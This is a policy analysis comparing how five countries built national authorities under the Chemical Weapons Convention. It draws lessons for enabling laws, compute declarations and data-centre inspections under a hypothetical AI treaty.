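Canada was nearly as quick as Japan at first. The government introduced Bill C-87, the House of Commons of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995), on 1 May 1995, and it received royal assent 73 days later. Canada ratified the convention that September, according to the Government of Canada's treaty series. But the cabinet did not bring most of the act into force until 1 January 2001, more than five years after assent, according to a note in the Government of Canada's bilingual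 edition. The ban on handling Schedule 1 chemicals without authorisation followed on 1 July 2004. The regulations for those chemicals also date from 2004, as the Government of Canada's *Consolidated Index of Statutory Instruments* (2005) shows, so officials may have needed the extra time to write the licensing rules.

For its first three years and eight months under the Convention, Canada had no power under this act to compel a declaration. It still made an initial declaration after the Convention took effect, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian National Authority to the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Companies presumably supplied the figures voluntarily or under other laws. The authority, an office in the foreign ministry, now collects the data, licenses Schedule 1 chemicals and helps run the inspections.

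Singapore ratified first and legislated three years later. According to the legislative history in the Law Revision Commission's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (2000), the current edition of the statute, the government introduced the bill on 21 February 2000, Parliament held the second and third readings on a single day in April, and the act took effect on 1 June. Singapore's original *Chemical Weapons Prohibition Act 2000* (2000) let the minister appoint a special Director for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but a 2007 amendment gave the work to the head of customs. Singapore Customs' *Legislation* explains that the foreign ministry leads on policy while customs administers the act as the national authority. Singapore thus decided after seven years that it didn't need a separate office for work that customs could do alongside its usual trade controls.

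India did the reverse of Canada, opening an office long before it had a law. In 1997 it set up the National Authority for Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC) in the Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the work of the ministries. NTI's *India Chemical Overview* dates this to 29 April, though the formal resolution appears to have come a week later. The new office had a harder task than most, because that June India declared a stockpile of chemical weapons after years of denying that it had any. Parliament passed the enabling act in 2000, but NACWC's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 1 July 2005 as the date it took effect, under a notification issued two weeks earlier. For its first eight years, the office could deal with the OPCW on India's behalf but lacked the act's powers over companies.

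NACWC has not moved since, and its website, which has notices from late 2026, still describes it as an office of the Cabinet Secretariat. Its chairperson has the rank of a ministry's top civil servant and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, according to the NACWC list of staff duties. The chemicals ministry also has a role. Its Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals administers the act, according to the department's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. India has therefore kept the authority at some distance from the officials responsible for the chemical industry. An AI authority in the Cabinet Secretariat would be similarly distant from the IndiaAI Mission, but it would lose easy access to the engineers and cyber officials under MeitY.

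None of the five governments made its authority independent of ministers. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* explicitly places the authority under the control of the central government, and Singapore's act makes the head of customs subject to the minister's directions. Other members of the Convention have accepted these arrangements, including the two authorities in industry ministries. This is some evidence that they would also accept an AI authority inside a ministry, at least if foreign inspectors could check its work on site. If the treaty's technical checks were still unreliable, they would have more reason to worry about who compiled the declarations.

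### What the intervals can predict

How long these governments took to set up a working authority depended partly on how long they were allowed to wait. The Convention entered into force four years and three months after the first signatures. Japan passed its law in half that time and delayed the inspection articles until it needed them. If an AI treaty took effect one year after signature, Japan might therefore be ready much sooner, or it might still have no law by then.

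The slow countries lost most of their time outside parliament. Singapore's delay came before the government introduced its bill, Canada's came after the bill had passed, and India's came partly before and partly after. Singapore's law was in force 101 days after the bill was introduced, and Canada's Parliament passed its act in less time than that. A government that wanted an AI authority quickly could probably get its bill through within months, but it would still have to write the regulations, choose the authority and hire its staff. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a chip register within 120 days, only 19 days more than Singapore needed for the bill alone.

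Ratifying the Convention did not mean that a country was ready to carry it out. Singapore and India ratified without an enabling law, and Canada had passed one but not brought it into force. The Convention required every member to legislate, but members had no quick way to make one another comply. In October 2003 they adopted an action plan to press the many states that still lacked adequate laws, with a target date of November 2005. India's act took effect four months before that date, so the pressure may have helped. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by admitting a state only once its enabling law is in force. Requiring only that parliament had passed a law would not have prevented the delay in Canada.

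Five cases are too few to give a probability that a sixth law will be ready on time. These five countries also have capable civil services and ended up with working authorities, so they are weak evidence about states that never managed to create one. The chemical industry was also an easier subject for a first law than AI is. By 1993 governments had regulated chemical plants for decades because of pollution and accidents. They knew where most of the large plants were, and firms could weigh what they produced. The negotiators had also written detailed lists and procedures, which a domestic statute could adopt by reference. Canada's act, for example, mostly defines its terms by referring to the Convention. Legislators would have to wait for comparable annexes before passing an AI bill, and officials would have to find processors they had never been asked to count.

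A crisis could speed up legislation, as it may have in Japan. The subway attack was a chemical weapons attack in the capital, so the law's purpose was already clear to the Diet. A comparable AI disaster might produce a law faster than any of these intervals suggest. But that law might address the misuse of finished models, the subject of most AI bills in these countries, without regulating training runs.

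A delay would matter more for AI. The chemicals on the Convention's schedules have changed little since 1993, so Canada's act was still useful when it took effect eight years after signature. A compute threshold set in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, would have been useless eight years later, in 2026. An AI statute should therefore leave numerical thresholds to regulations, as the chemical statutes do with most reporting details.

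### Clauses from Canada and Singapore

The Canadian and Singaporean statutes are short, and both contain the powers that their countries' AI rules lack. The table paraphrases the main clauses of the Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995) and the Law Revision Commission edition of Singapore's act.

| | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Regular information | companies that make, use or trade the relevant chemicals file what the regulations require, on time, and keep records in Canada | companies file particulars and periodic reports with customs and keep records |
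| Special demands | the minister may send a notice to anyone he reasonably believes has relevant information | the head of customs may send a notice to anyone who can give information needed for a declaration |
| Entry | with the consent of the person in control, or with a warrant; none needed in an emergency that makes getting one impracticable | with consent, or with a magistrate's warrant normally valid for 14 days |
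| Escort | an official may accompany the inspectors and order the site to give them access | an official may accompany the inspectors and use their own powers to search, copy, interview and operate equipment |
| Obstruction | up to C$500,000 and five years in prison | up to S$15,000 and 12 months in prison |

The information clauses would need the least rewriting. An AI law could replace the chemicals with processors and training runs and keep the rest. The special demands are particularly useful because they can extend beyond the industry. With a clause like Canada's, an authority could ask a power company which customers had requested several megawatts, or ask a dealer where it had delivered a shipment of chips. Canada's act also binds the provinces, so such a clause could cover the utilities they own.

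In Singapore, refusing to comply with a notice can bring a fine of up to S$6,000, up to six months in prison, or both. A false declaration can bring a fine of up to S$10,000 and up to two years in prison. The heavier penalty for lying makes sense because a false form is harder to detect than a missing one and may take an inspection to discover. The Korean AI Act has no comparable penalty for a false report.

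Canada and Singapore both allow routine visits without suspicion, but they define the places that inspectors may enter differently. Canada's clause covers places for which somebody has filed information and places under special procedures for suspected violations. If a company should have declared and didn't, inspectors couldn't use the ordinary right of entry, and the authorities would need one of those procedures or a criminal investigation. In Singapore, inspectors may enter any premises to which the Convention's industry rules apply, whether or not the owner has filed anything. Singapore's own officials may also enter any premises to check compliance with the act. An AI law should copy the Singapore wording, because many owners of small clusters will fail to declare, some because they have never heard of the rule.

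Canada's warrant clause is better suited to short notice than Singapore's. A justice may issue the warrant without hearing the owner, and before anyone has been refused entry if there are reasonable grounds to expect a refusal. With 48 hours' notice of a visit to a hostile data centre, the authority could have the warrant ready when the team landed. In Singapore, a magistrate must be satisfied that the owner has refused consent or that officials cannot obtain it. Officials in both countries may use force under a warrant, but in Canada only if the warrant allows it and a police officer or other peace officer is with them.

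The escort clauses need the most care. A Canadian official can order a site to let inspectors copy anything in its electronic information systems and take the copies away. At a chemical plant, inspectors would mostly copy production and sales records, but at a data centre they could copy the weights of an unreleased model, worth billions of dollars to a thief. An AI law could keep the official's power to order access to rooms, machines and staff, but it should let inspectors copy only listed records, such as power readings and job logs, and take nothing else away. Singapore's power to operate electronic equipment raises a similar problem, since a mistake could interrupt a training run or expose another customer's data. The act requires only a reasonable belief that operating the equipment will not damage it, so an AI law would need to protect the data as well.

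Canada's act also lets international inspectors install monitoring instruments and seals where the Convention provides for them. For AI, the instruments might be sensors on the power supply or devices on the network between chips. Japan's statute makes it an offence to remove or damage such equipment without good reason, and an AI law could copy that provision almost word for word.

Canada has the stronger penalties. Its maximum fine is C$500,000 (about US$360,000), and each day an offence continues counts as a new offence, so ten days of obstruction could in theory cost a company C$5 million. This is close to the daily penalty that Korea's AI Act would need, although a developer with a billion-dollar training run might still prefer to pay. Prison for individual managers could be a better deterrent for such companies. Singapore does not punish an owner who merely refuses consent when officials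 have no warrant, which is fair, since consent would otherwise mean little.

Both statutes also make it legal to send company secrets abroad. Officials must keep the information confidential, but they may disclose it to carry out the country's obligations under the Convention. A similar sentence would fill the gaps in the Japanese AI outline and Singapore's infrastructure law. Canada goes further and generally bars courts from demanding the information in unrelated lawsuits. Developers who often sue one another would probably value this more than a general promise of secrecy.

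The clauses on staff would make it easy to involve the AI institutes. Canada's minister can designate "any portion of the federal public administration" as the national authority and name other people as its representatives. Singapore's head of customs can appoint inspectors from outside customs. If an AI law copied these provisions, researchers from CAISI or Nanyang could accompany foreign teams without belonging to the authority.

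### Japan's ministry and its inspection agency

Japan went further than Canada and Singapore by naming a technical body, the National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE), in its statute. NITE does much of the inspection work, while the economy ministry, METI, holds the powers, including the power to issue orders. The foreign ministry handles diplomacy, and the OPCW lists one of that ministry's divisions as the contact in Tokyo.

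When the OPCW chooses a Japanese plant for a routine inspection, its inspectors may enter it under Article 30 of the act, examine and photograph records and other items, question people, and take, without payment, the smallest samples they need. A METI official must be present, and in certain cases a foreign ministry official too. The economy minister may also have NITE attend, and must then give it the location and any other necessary instructions. NITE's staff carry identification and show it to the people at the site.

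The English text of Article 30 says that NITE "observes" the inspection, which understates its role. NITE's *On-Site Inspection* describes the agency as the main member of the Japanese side and says it both observes and supports the verification. After the visit, the minister can require the people concerned to report on whatever the inspectors examined, so that Japan can answer the OPCW's questions. If the OPCW or another member state asks for an explanation under the Convention, the minister can also demand a report from anyone who handles the relevant chemicals and from "other persons". An AI authority would need the same power to demand explanations when a treaty organisation found a discrepancy in a declaration.

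NITE also carries out domestic inspections. Under Article 33, the minister can send it to the premises of companies that are licensed to make, import or use the most dangerous chemicals, or that have to destroy them. NITE may examine records, question people and take samples there, and must report the results to the minister. It may not use these visits for a criminal investigation. The minister can give NITE orders about its work, and a NITE officer who disobeys one faces a civil fine of up to ¥200,000. A company that objects to NITE's sampling can ask the minister to review it.

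METI can inspect only the licensed companies and the few others that Article 33 lists, whereas the OPCW may enter ordinary plants that need no licence. For most of the chemical industry, METI therefore relies on declarations, demands for reports and OPCW visits. An AI law that copied this arrangement would leave Japan unable to inspect many data centres before the treaty organisation did. Letting the technical arm visit every declared site would be better, because Japan could then correct mistakes in its declaration first.

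The act punishes a company for failing to file a required declaration, filing a false one, or refusing or obstructing an inspection. The maximum fine is ¥300,000, or roughly $1,900. A licensed manufacturer that has been fined for breaking the act can also lose its licence and may not get a new one for three years. Ordinary plants only have to notify METI, so they have no licence to lose. Unlike the proposed AI amendment, the chemical act lets officials seek a fine without first asking for the missing declaration. Japan has applied this kind of direct penalty to chemical firms for almost thirty years, but its officials have rejected it for AI services.

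METI supervises both NITE and IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI. Both are incorporated administrative agencies, public corporations that do government work under a minister's supervision but have their own management and legal personality. But Japanese law places NITE in the class of these agencies closest to the civil service. NITE's staff are national civil servants and the minister sets its targets every year, while IPA's staff are not civil servants and its targets run for several years.

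This difference would matter for secrecy and discipline, because civil servants have a legal duty not to disclose what they learn at work. The Diet could impose an equivalent duty on IPA's staff, so their status need not prevent them from inspecting data centres. NITE's right to enter a chemical plant comes from articles in the chemical weapons act that mention it by name, not from its class of agency. The Diet could name IPA in similar articles in an AI treaty law.

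Legislation should name IPA, because J-AISI has no legal personality and could not receive statutory duties as a corporation the way NITE did. IPA could then assign the work internally to J-AISI's staff. The planned AI amendment may change J-AISI's legal status, but the drafts do not yet specify how.

NITE also had relevant experience from its time as part of the ministry, before it became a separate corporation in April 2001. It now checks documents and visits companies under another law, on new industrial chemicals, so its inspectors have work between OPCW visits. J-AISI has no comparable inspection work. If a treaty produced only a few visits a year, the institute's staff would need regular domestic inspections to keep their skills, and Japan's AI law does not yet provide for any.

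The chemical act also authorizes a single minister to instruct NITE, but the plan for J-AISI would divide responsibility between METI and the Cabinet Office. If both could give instructions during an inspection, staff at the site might receive conflicting ones with a treaty deadline approaching. An AI law that copied the NITE articles would have to specify which minister could give instructions.

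## One set of treaty duties applied to all five countries

Each of the five governments already has a national authority for chemicals. To compare how close they are to having one for AI, suppose all five join the same treaty. The treaty and companies in this example are invented.

The treaty takes effect on 1 January 2027. By 31 January each member must declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and every data centre with a critical IT load of at least 10 MW. It must list runs on its territory and runs its companies carry out abroad, if they are ongoing or ended within the past year. It must update the list yearly and admit inspectors at five days' notice, as it would at a Schedule 3 chemical plant, but it does not have to stop any training run.

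A 10 MW site holds about 8,000 H100 processors. They would perform 10^26 FLOP in just under five months at full speed, or in about a year at a more realistic 40 per cent. A smaller site with chips of that generation could hardly train a declarable model alone. These terms are much milder than those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They also suit Korea and Singapore unusually well, because Korea's AI law has the same compute threshold and Singapore's resilience licence starts at the same size of site.

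In each country, a local company owns a 20 MW data centre and rents all of it to a foreign developer. The developer spent 2026 training a model there with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps the model for its own use. The local company should declare the data centre and the developer should declare the training run, but neither wants to. On 1 March the treaty organisation announces an inspection for 6 March.

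### Where the process stops

Finding the building is the easiest duty, because a 20 MW site needs a large grid connection. Singapore's IMDA would learn of it from the operator's licence application. Operators have six months to apply once the new law takes effect, however, so the list would be incomplete on 31 January. Korea's science ministry and India's MeitY know the data centres they support but might miss one whose operator never asked for support. Japan's ministers could ask for help under the AI law, and Canada's ISED could ask the electric utilities, but neither government could require an answer.

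Finding the training run is harder, because a data center looks much the same from outside whether its processors are training a model or answering chatbot users.

The second duty is to compel the declarations, and none of the five countries could make the developer declare its run. Korea's ministry would look to Article 32, but that article doesn't cover the developer because it provides no AI to anyone. Japan can only ask for declarations, and its planned amendment would probably miss both companies because neither offers an AI service to the Japanese public. Canada has no provision for compelling them. India's CERT-In could send a demand to either company under section 70B, but only for a cybersecurity purpose. Singapore comes closest, because IMDA could make the licensed operator declare its building, but it couldn't make the developer declare its run.

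Suppose the developer then volunteers a false figure of 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. An engineer could test it by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. About 16,000 H100s in a 20 MW building, working for a year at 40 per cent of full speed, perform about 2 × 10^26 operations. The engineer would need a chip count, electricity readings and job logs to show that the machines were busy with one training run. No law stops the five institutes from learning to do this, but none has shown that it can. J-AISI comes closest in its work on standards. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) covers conformity assessment, which means checking a product or process against a written standard.

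The work would require a modest number of engineers. In Singapore, up to 47 sites might have to declare, if two-thirds of the country's roughly 70 data centres are large enough. If three people each spent a week at every site and two more weeks on its paperwork each year, the work would take about 2,100 working days a year, or ten full-time staff.

In all five countries, the inspection on 6 March depends on the owner's consent. If the owner agrees, any of the governments could send an official to meet the team and take it to the site. If the owner refuses, Japan, Canada and India have no power to enter the site. Korea's ministry could not rely on Article 40, because nobody suspects either company of breaking the AI Act. In Singapore, five days would probably be enough for IMDA to obtain a warrant to check the operator's compliance with its licence, but the foreign inspectors would have to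 wait outside, and IMDA's officers could not use the visit to enforce a limit on training. A refusal would therefore put all five states in breach of the treaty.

Confidentiality would also be a problem, because none of the five countries' AI or infrastructure laws include a rule for sending a company's training records to a treaty organisation. A company could consent to the transfer, but the company in this example would not.

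Only the operator in Singapore would risk a serious penalty, and only for lying or withholding documents about its own business. Korea can impose its fine only after a procedure that does not apply here, and Indian prosecutors would struggle to charge a company for refusing a demand that CERT-In had no right to make.

Acting as the national contact for the treaty organisation is the only duty that all five countries could take on without a new law. A cabinet can name a contact office quickly. India could use CERT-In's 24-hour desk, and Canada could use the foreign ministry office that already handles chemical inspections. But such an office can correspond with an inspectorate for years without the power to make companies disclose information, as India found between 1997 and 2005.

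The table rates the bodies most likely to share the work in each country.

| | Legal basis | Power to compel information | Power of entry | Staff | Independence | Missing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI law for the government; none for J-AISI | none; planned for providers of powerful services | none; undecided in the planned bill | J-AISI had 31 in early 2026 and aims for 200 | under ministers; METI promotes industry | duties on chip owners and developers; routine entry; a role for IPA |
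| Korea | AI Basic Act | reports from providers above 10^26 FLOP; other material on suspicion | on suspicion or complaint; weak penalty for refusal | ministry officials; researchers at ETRI | under a minister; the ministry promotes AI | wider duties; routine entry; much higher fines |
| Singapore | statute for IMDA; new infrastructure law from early 2027 | over licensed data centres and cloud providers | with a warrant, without suspicion | IMDA officers; researchers at Nanyang | under a minister; IMDA promotes the digital economy | duties on developers and unlicensed owners; a treaty purpose for entry |
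| Canada | statute for ISED; none for CAISI | none for training runs | none for data centres | budget for perhaps 30 at CAISI and the NRC | under a minister; ISED promotes industry | a complete enabling act |
| India | statute for CERT-In; none for the institute | CERT-In, for cybersecurity only | none | no director named; researchers at the spokes | under a minister; the Mission pays firms it would check | a complete enabling act and a legal status for the institute |

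The countries differ least in independence, so a treaty partner choosing among them would learn more from the columns on powers.

### Existing powers, pending bills and new acts

A government could start at once with its existing powers. Singapore could probably fill in most of the data-centre half of its declaration from licence records, if it found a lawful way to send them abroad. Korea could pass on whatever developers report under Article 32. Relying on existing powers would be a reasonable stopgap for a first year, much like the initial chemical declaration Canada made before its act was in force. But it would leave out the developer in the example, and a company could avoid the treaty by arranging its business the same way.

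Adding treaty clauses to a bill already in preparation would save time, and three of the countries have such a bill or may soon have one. Japan's amendment is the most advanced, but it is due in the Diet in 2027, and a treaty text is unlikely to be ready by then. India has promised a consultation paper. Korea's ministry has begun an early review of its Act and set up a forum for industry, academics and civil society to propose changes, according to MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*.

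The drafters could get around this with a single clause letting the government demand the reports it needs to carry out an AI agreement the Diet has approved. Cabinet orders could set the thresholds later. Officials who reject regulating AI development would probably resist even that, but another chance to add it may come soon. The cabinet adopted its first AI plan in December 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan* (2026) followed less than seven months later. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本のAI法制* (2026) points out that the new plan promises active and constant review of the country's AI rules, including the AI law.

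Canada needs a new act, and India probably does too, because its planned AI law may deal mainly with finished models. A new act takes longest but can fit the treaty exactly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow bill on the most advanced AI. The government could bring the bill into effect in stages, and the authorities would set thresholds, reporting formats and similar details. This approach would also suit Canada and India.

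The estimates below measure the time from the day negotiators settle the treaty's text to the day the authority can compel a declaration and bring in inspectors. They assume that the government gives the law priority, that no election interrupts it, and that the authority recruits staff while officials write the regulations. Each country's estimate is the total time for three stages: drafting and consultation, passage through parliament, and preparation before the powers take effect.

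- **Singapore, 8 to 16 months** (4–8 for drafting, 1–2 in Parliament, 3–6 for preparation). Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill within about a month, and IMDA will already have inspectors of a kind.
- **Korea, 13 to 29 months** (4–8, 2–8, 7–13). An amendment is shorter than a new act, but companies would fight routine visits. The AI Basic Act took effect 13 months after the Assembly passed it. Even so, preparations during 2025 were insufficient, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.
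- **Japan, 16 to 31 months** (8–14, 2–5, 6–12). The drafting stage includes a wait for the Diet's yearly ordinary session. The 2025 AI law was in full effect about three months after it passed, but Japan had no inspectors to train for it.
- **Canada, 17 to 44 months** (8–14, 3–12, 6–18). Parliament can be quick with a narrow law. The upper figure assumes that the treaty's deadline prevents another delay of more than five years like the one that followed the chemical act.
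- **India, 20 to 52 months** (8–16, 3–9, 9–27). The government took 27 months to issue the rules under its data protection act of August 2023. It would also have to finish setting up the institute.

These ranges are rough judgements and exclude the chance that a parliament rejects the law. The upper figures are more useful to a negotiator than the lower ones because developers can exploit a gap left by even one late member. Two years between signature and entry into force would cover Singapore's whole range and more than half of Korea's and Japan's, but only the fastest cases in Canada and India.

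Governments could shorten the wait by drafting their laws during the negotiations. Without the first stage, the wait falls to 4–8 months for Singapore, 9–21 for Korea, 8–17 for Japan, 9–30 for Canada and 12–36 for India. Japan would then be slightly faster than Korea, because most of Japan's extra time goes into drafting. The saving disappears if negotiators change the thresholds or inspection rules late in the talks and the drafters have to start again.

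### Would developers stop sharing their models?

A law could give the institutes a part in inspections, but developers might then stop showing them unreleased models voluntarily.

Government testing of AI models began with voluntary agreements. In the talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former adviser to the American institute says the Biden administration negotiated with the heads of leading AI companies in 2023. The companies agreed to let the government test their newest models before release, chiefly for national security dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. Britain obtained a similar commitment from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic before its AI summit that year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that within six months, evaluating models had become the British institute's dominant approach. Japan's institute followed the same pattern, at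 least on paper. Whittaker's *AI Safety Institutes* cites a study which found that the functions shared by the British, American and Japanese institutes centred on safety evaluations.

Voluntary access can be valuable. When Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, it allowed only one body outside the United States, the British institute, to judge the model's safety. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that within a week the institute warned publicly that Mythos could hack into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. An institute that waited for a legal order might have been much slower.

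The Tony Blair Institute argues that the British institute should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. This worry is reasonable, because engineers who find a flaw in a cooperative test can help the developer fix it, but if they also have to report breaches to an authority that can impose fines, the developer's lawyers will want to decide what the engineers see.

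A common reply is that a ministry or regulator should give the orders and the institute should advise. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in July 2026 for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. It praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but said that the institute still relied on companies' cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The two think tanks disagree less than they seem to, because both leave room for an institute that tests models and a separate body that gives orders.

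A developer will care more about where its information goes than about which office signs the order. Suppose an institute engineer, during a voluntary test of a company's model, finds a log of an undeclared training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the engineer has to keep quiet, other treaty members will think the authority is hiding violations. If the engineer has to report it, the next developer will be more careful about what it shares. The enabling law has to settle this in advance. It should probably require staff to report a false or missing declaration but protect everything else a company reveals in a voluntary test.

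Such a rule would do less damage under this treaty than under a law on model safety. The treaty covers how much computing was done and where, while voluntary tests measure how a model behaves. Testers can check whether a model helps people make weapons without knowing how many chips trained it, so a developer could withhold its training logs without spoiling the test. The institute could also put its testers and treaty engineers in separate teams with separate files, though a small institute may not have enough people to do this.

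Europe will provide some evidence. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the British institute with the European AI Office, a part of the European Commission with an overlapping mandate. It sorts their possible dealings into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, while the British institute still has no such power. If developers now volunteer less to the AI Office than to the British institute, the objection will look stronger, but a few months of enforcement is too short a period to tell.

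The five countries would lose little at present. Nobody in them could judge Mythos before the public knew about it, unless Anthropic arranged this privately. The Japanese, Canadian and Indian institutes have shown little sign of having privileged access to lose.

They might lose more in future. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* noted of the early American agreements that companies already have to weigh protecting their technology against requests from a growing list of national institutes. A company that wanted to deal with fewer institutes could first stop cooperating with those that work for inspectors. But it would also have reasons to keep cooperating. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A developer that wants to know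 whether its model could help build a nerve agent cannot hire a private tester with the same knowledge.

A government that took the objection very seriously could keep its AI institute out of treaty work altogether. Japan could use another public technical agency, and Canada could use NRC engineers who did not work on CAISI's model tests. This would spread scarce experts over two bodies, but a treaty with few declarable training runs would not need many experts.

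### What there would be to inspect

Most companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese, and the best-known Korean, Canadian and Indian models appear to fall short of 10^26 FLOP. The training half of the declaration might therefore be empty in all five countries. A reader could fairly ask why these governments should pass laws and hire inspectors if they would have no qualifying training runs to report.

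Other members would need to know that the report was true. If inspectors visited only the United States and China, a developer that wanted to avoid them could rent machines in Singapore or Mumbai. An authority there could check the large data centres on its soil, whoever the customers were. The 20 MW site in the example would use about 175 gigawatt-hours in a year at full load. Inspectors could use steady consumption on that scale to decide which operator's customer records and job logs to ask for, though it would not prove that a training run took place, because a busy chatbot service can use just as much. They might find nothing at most sites, which is also the result chemical inspectors hope for.

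The authorities could also check domestic models that come close to the threshold. Suppose a Korean developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters and says it used 33 trillion tokens of text. By the rule of six operations per parameter for each token, the run took about 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer need not declare it. If the developer actually used 45 trillion tokens, the total is 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP and it should have declared the run. An engineer who visited and examined the logs and electricity readings could probably tell the difference, but without a visit the treaty organisation would have to rely on the developer's own figure.

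Foreign providers are the hardest to verify, because their machines are usually abroad. Korea's rule on local representatives helps a little. A national authority could ask the representative for the size of a training run and compare the answer with what the developer's home state had declared. A mismatch would give the treaty organisation a reason to question the home state, if that state was a member. But Asia Economy reported when the ministry published its draft decree that the representative may be a law firm, which is unlikely to know how the model was trained. The enabling law would have to make the foreign company itself liable for what its representative tells the authority.
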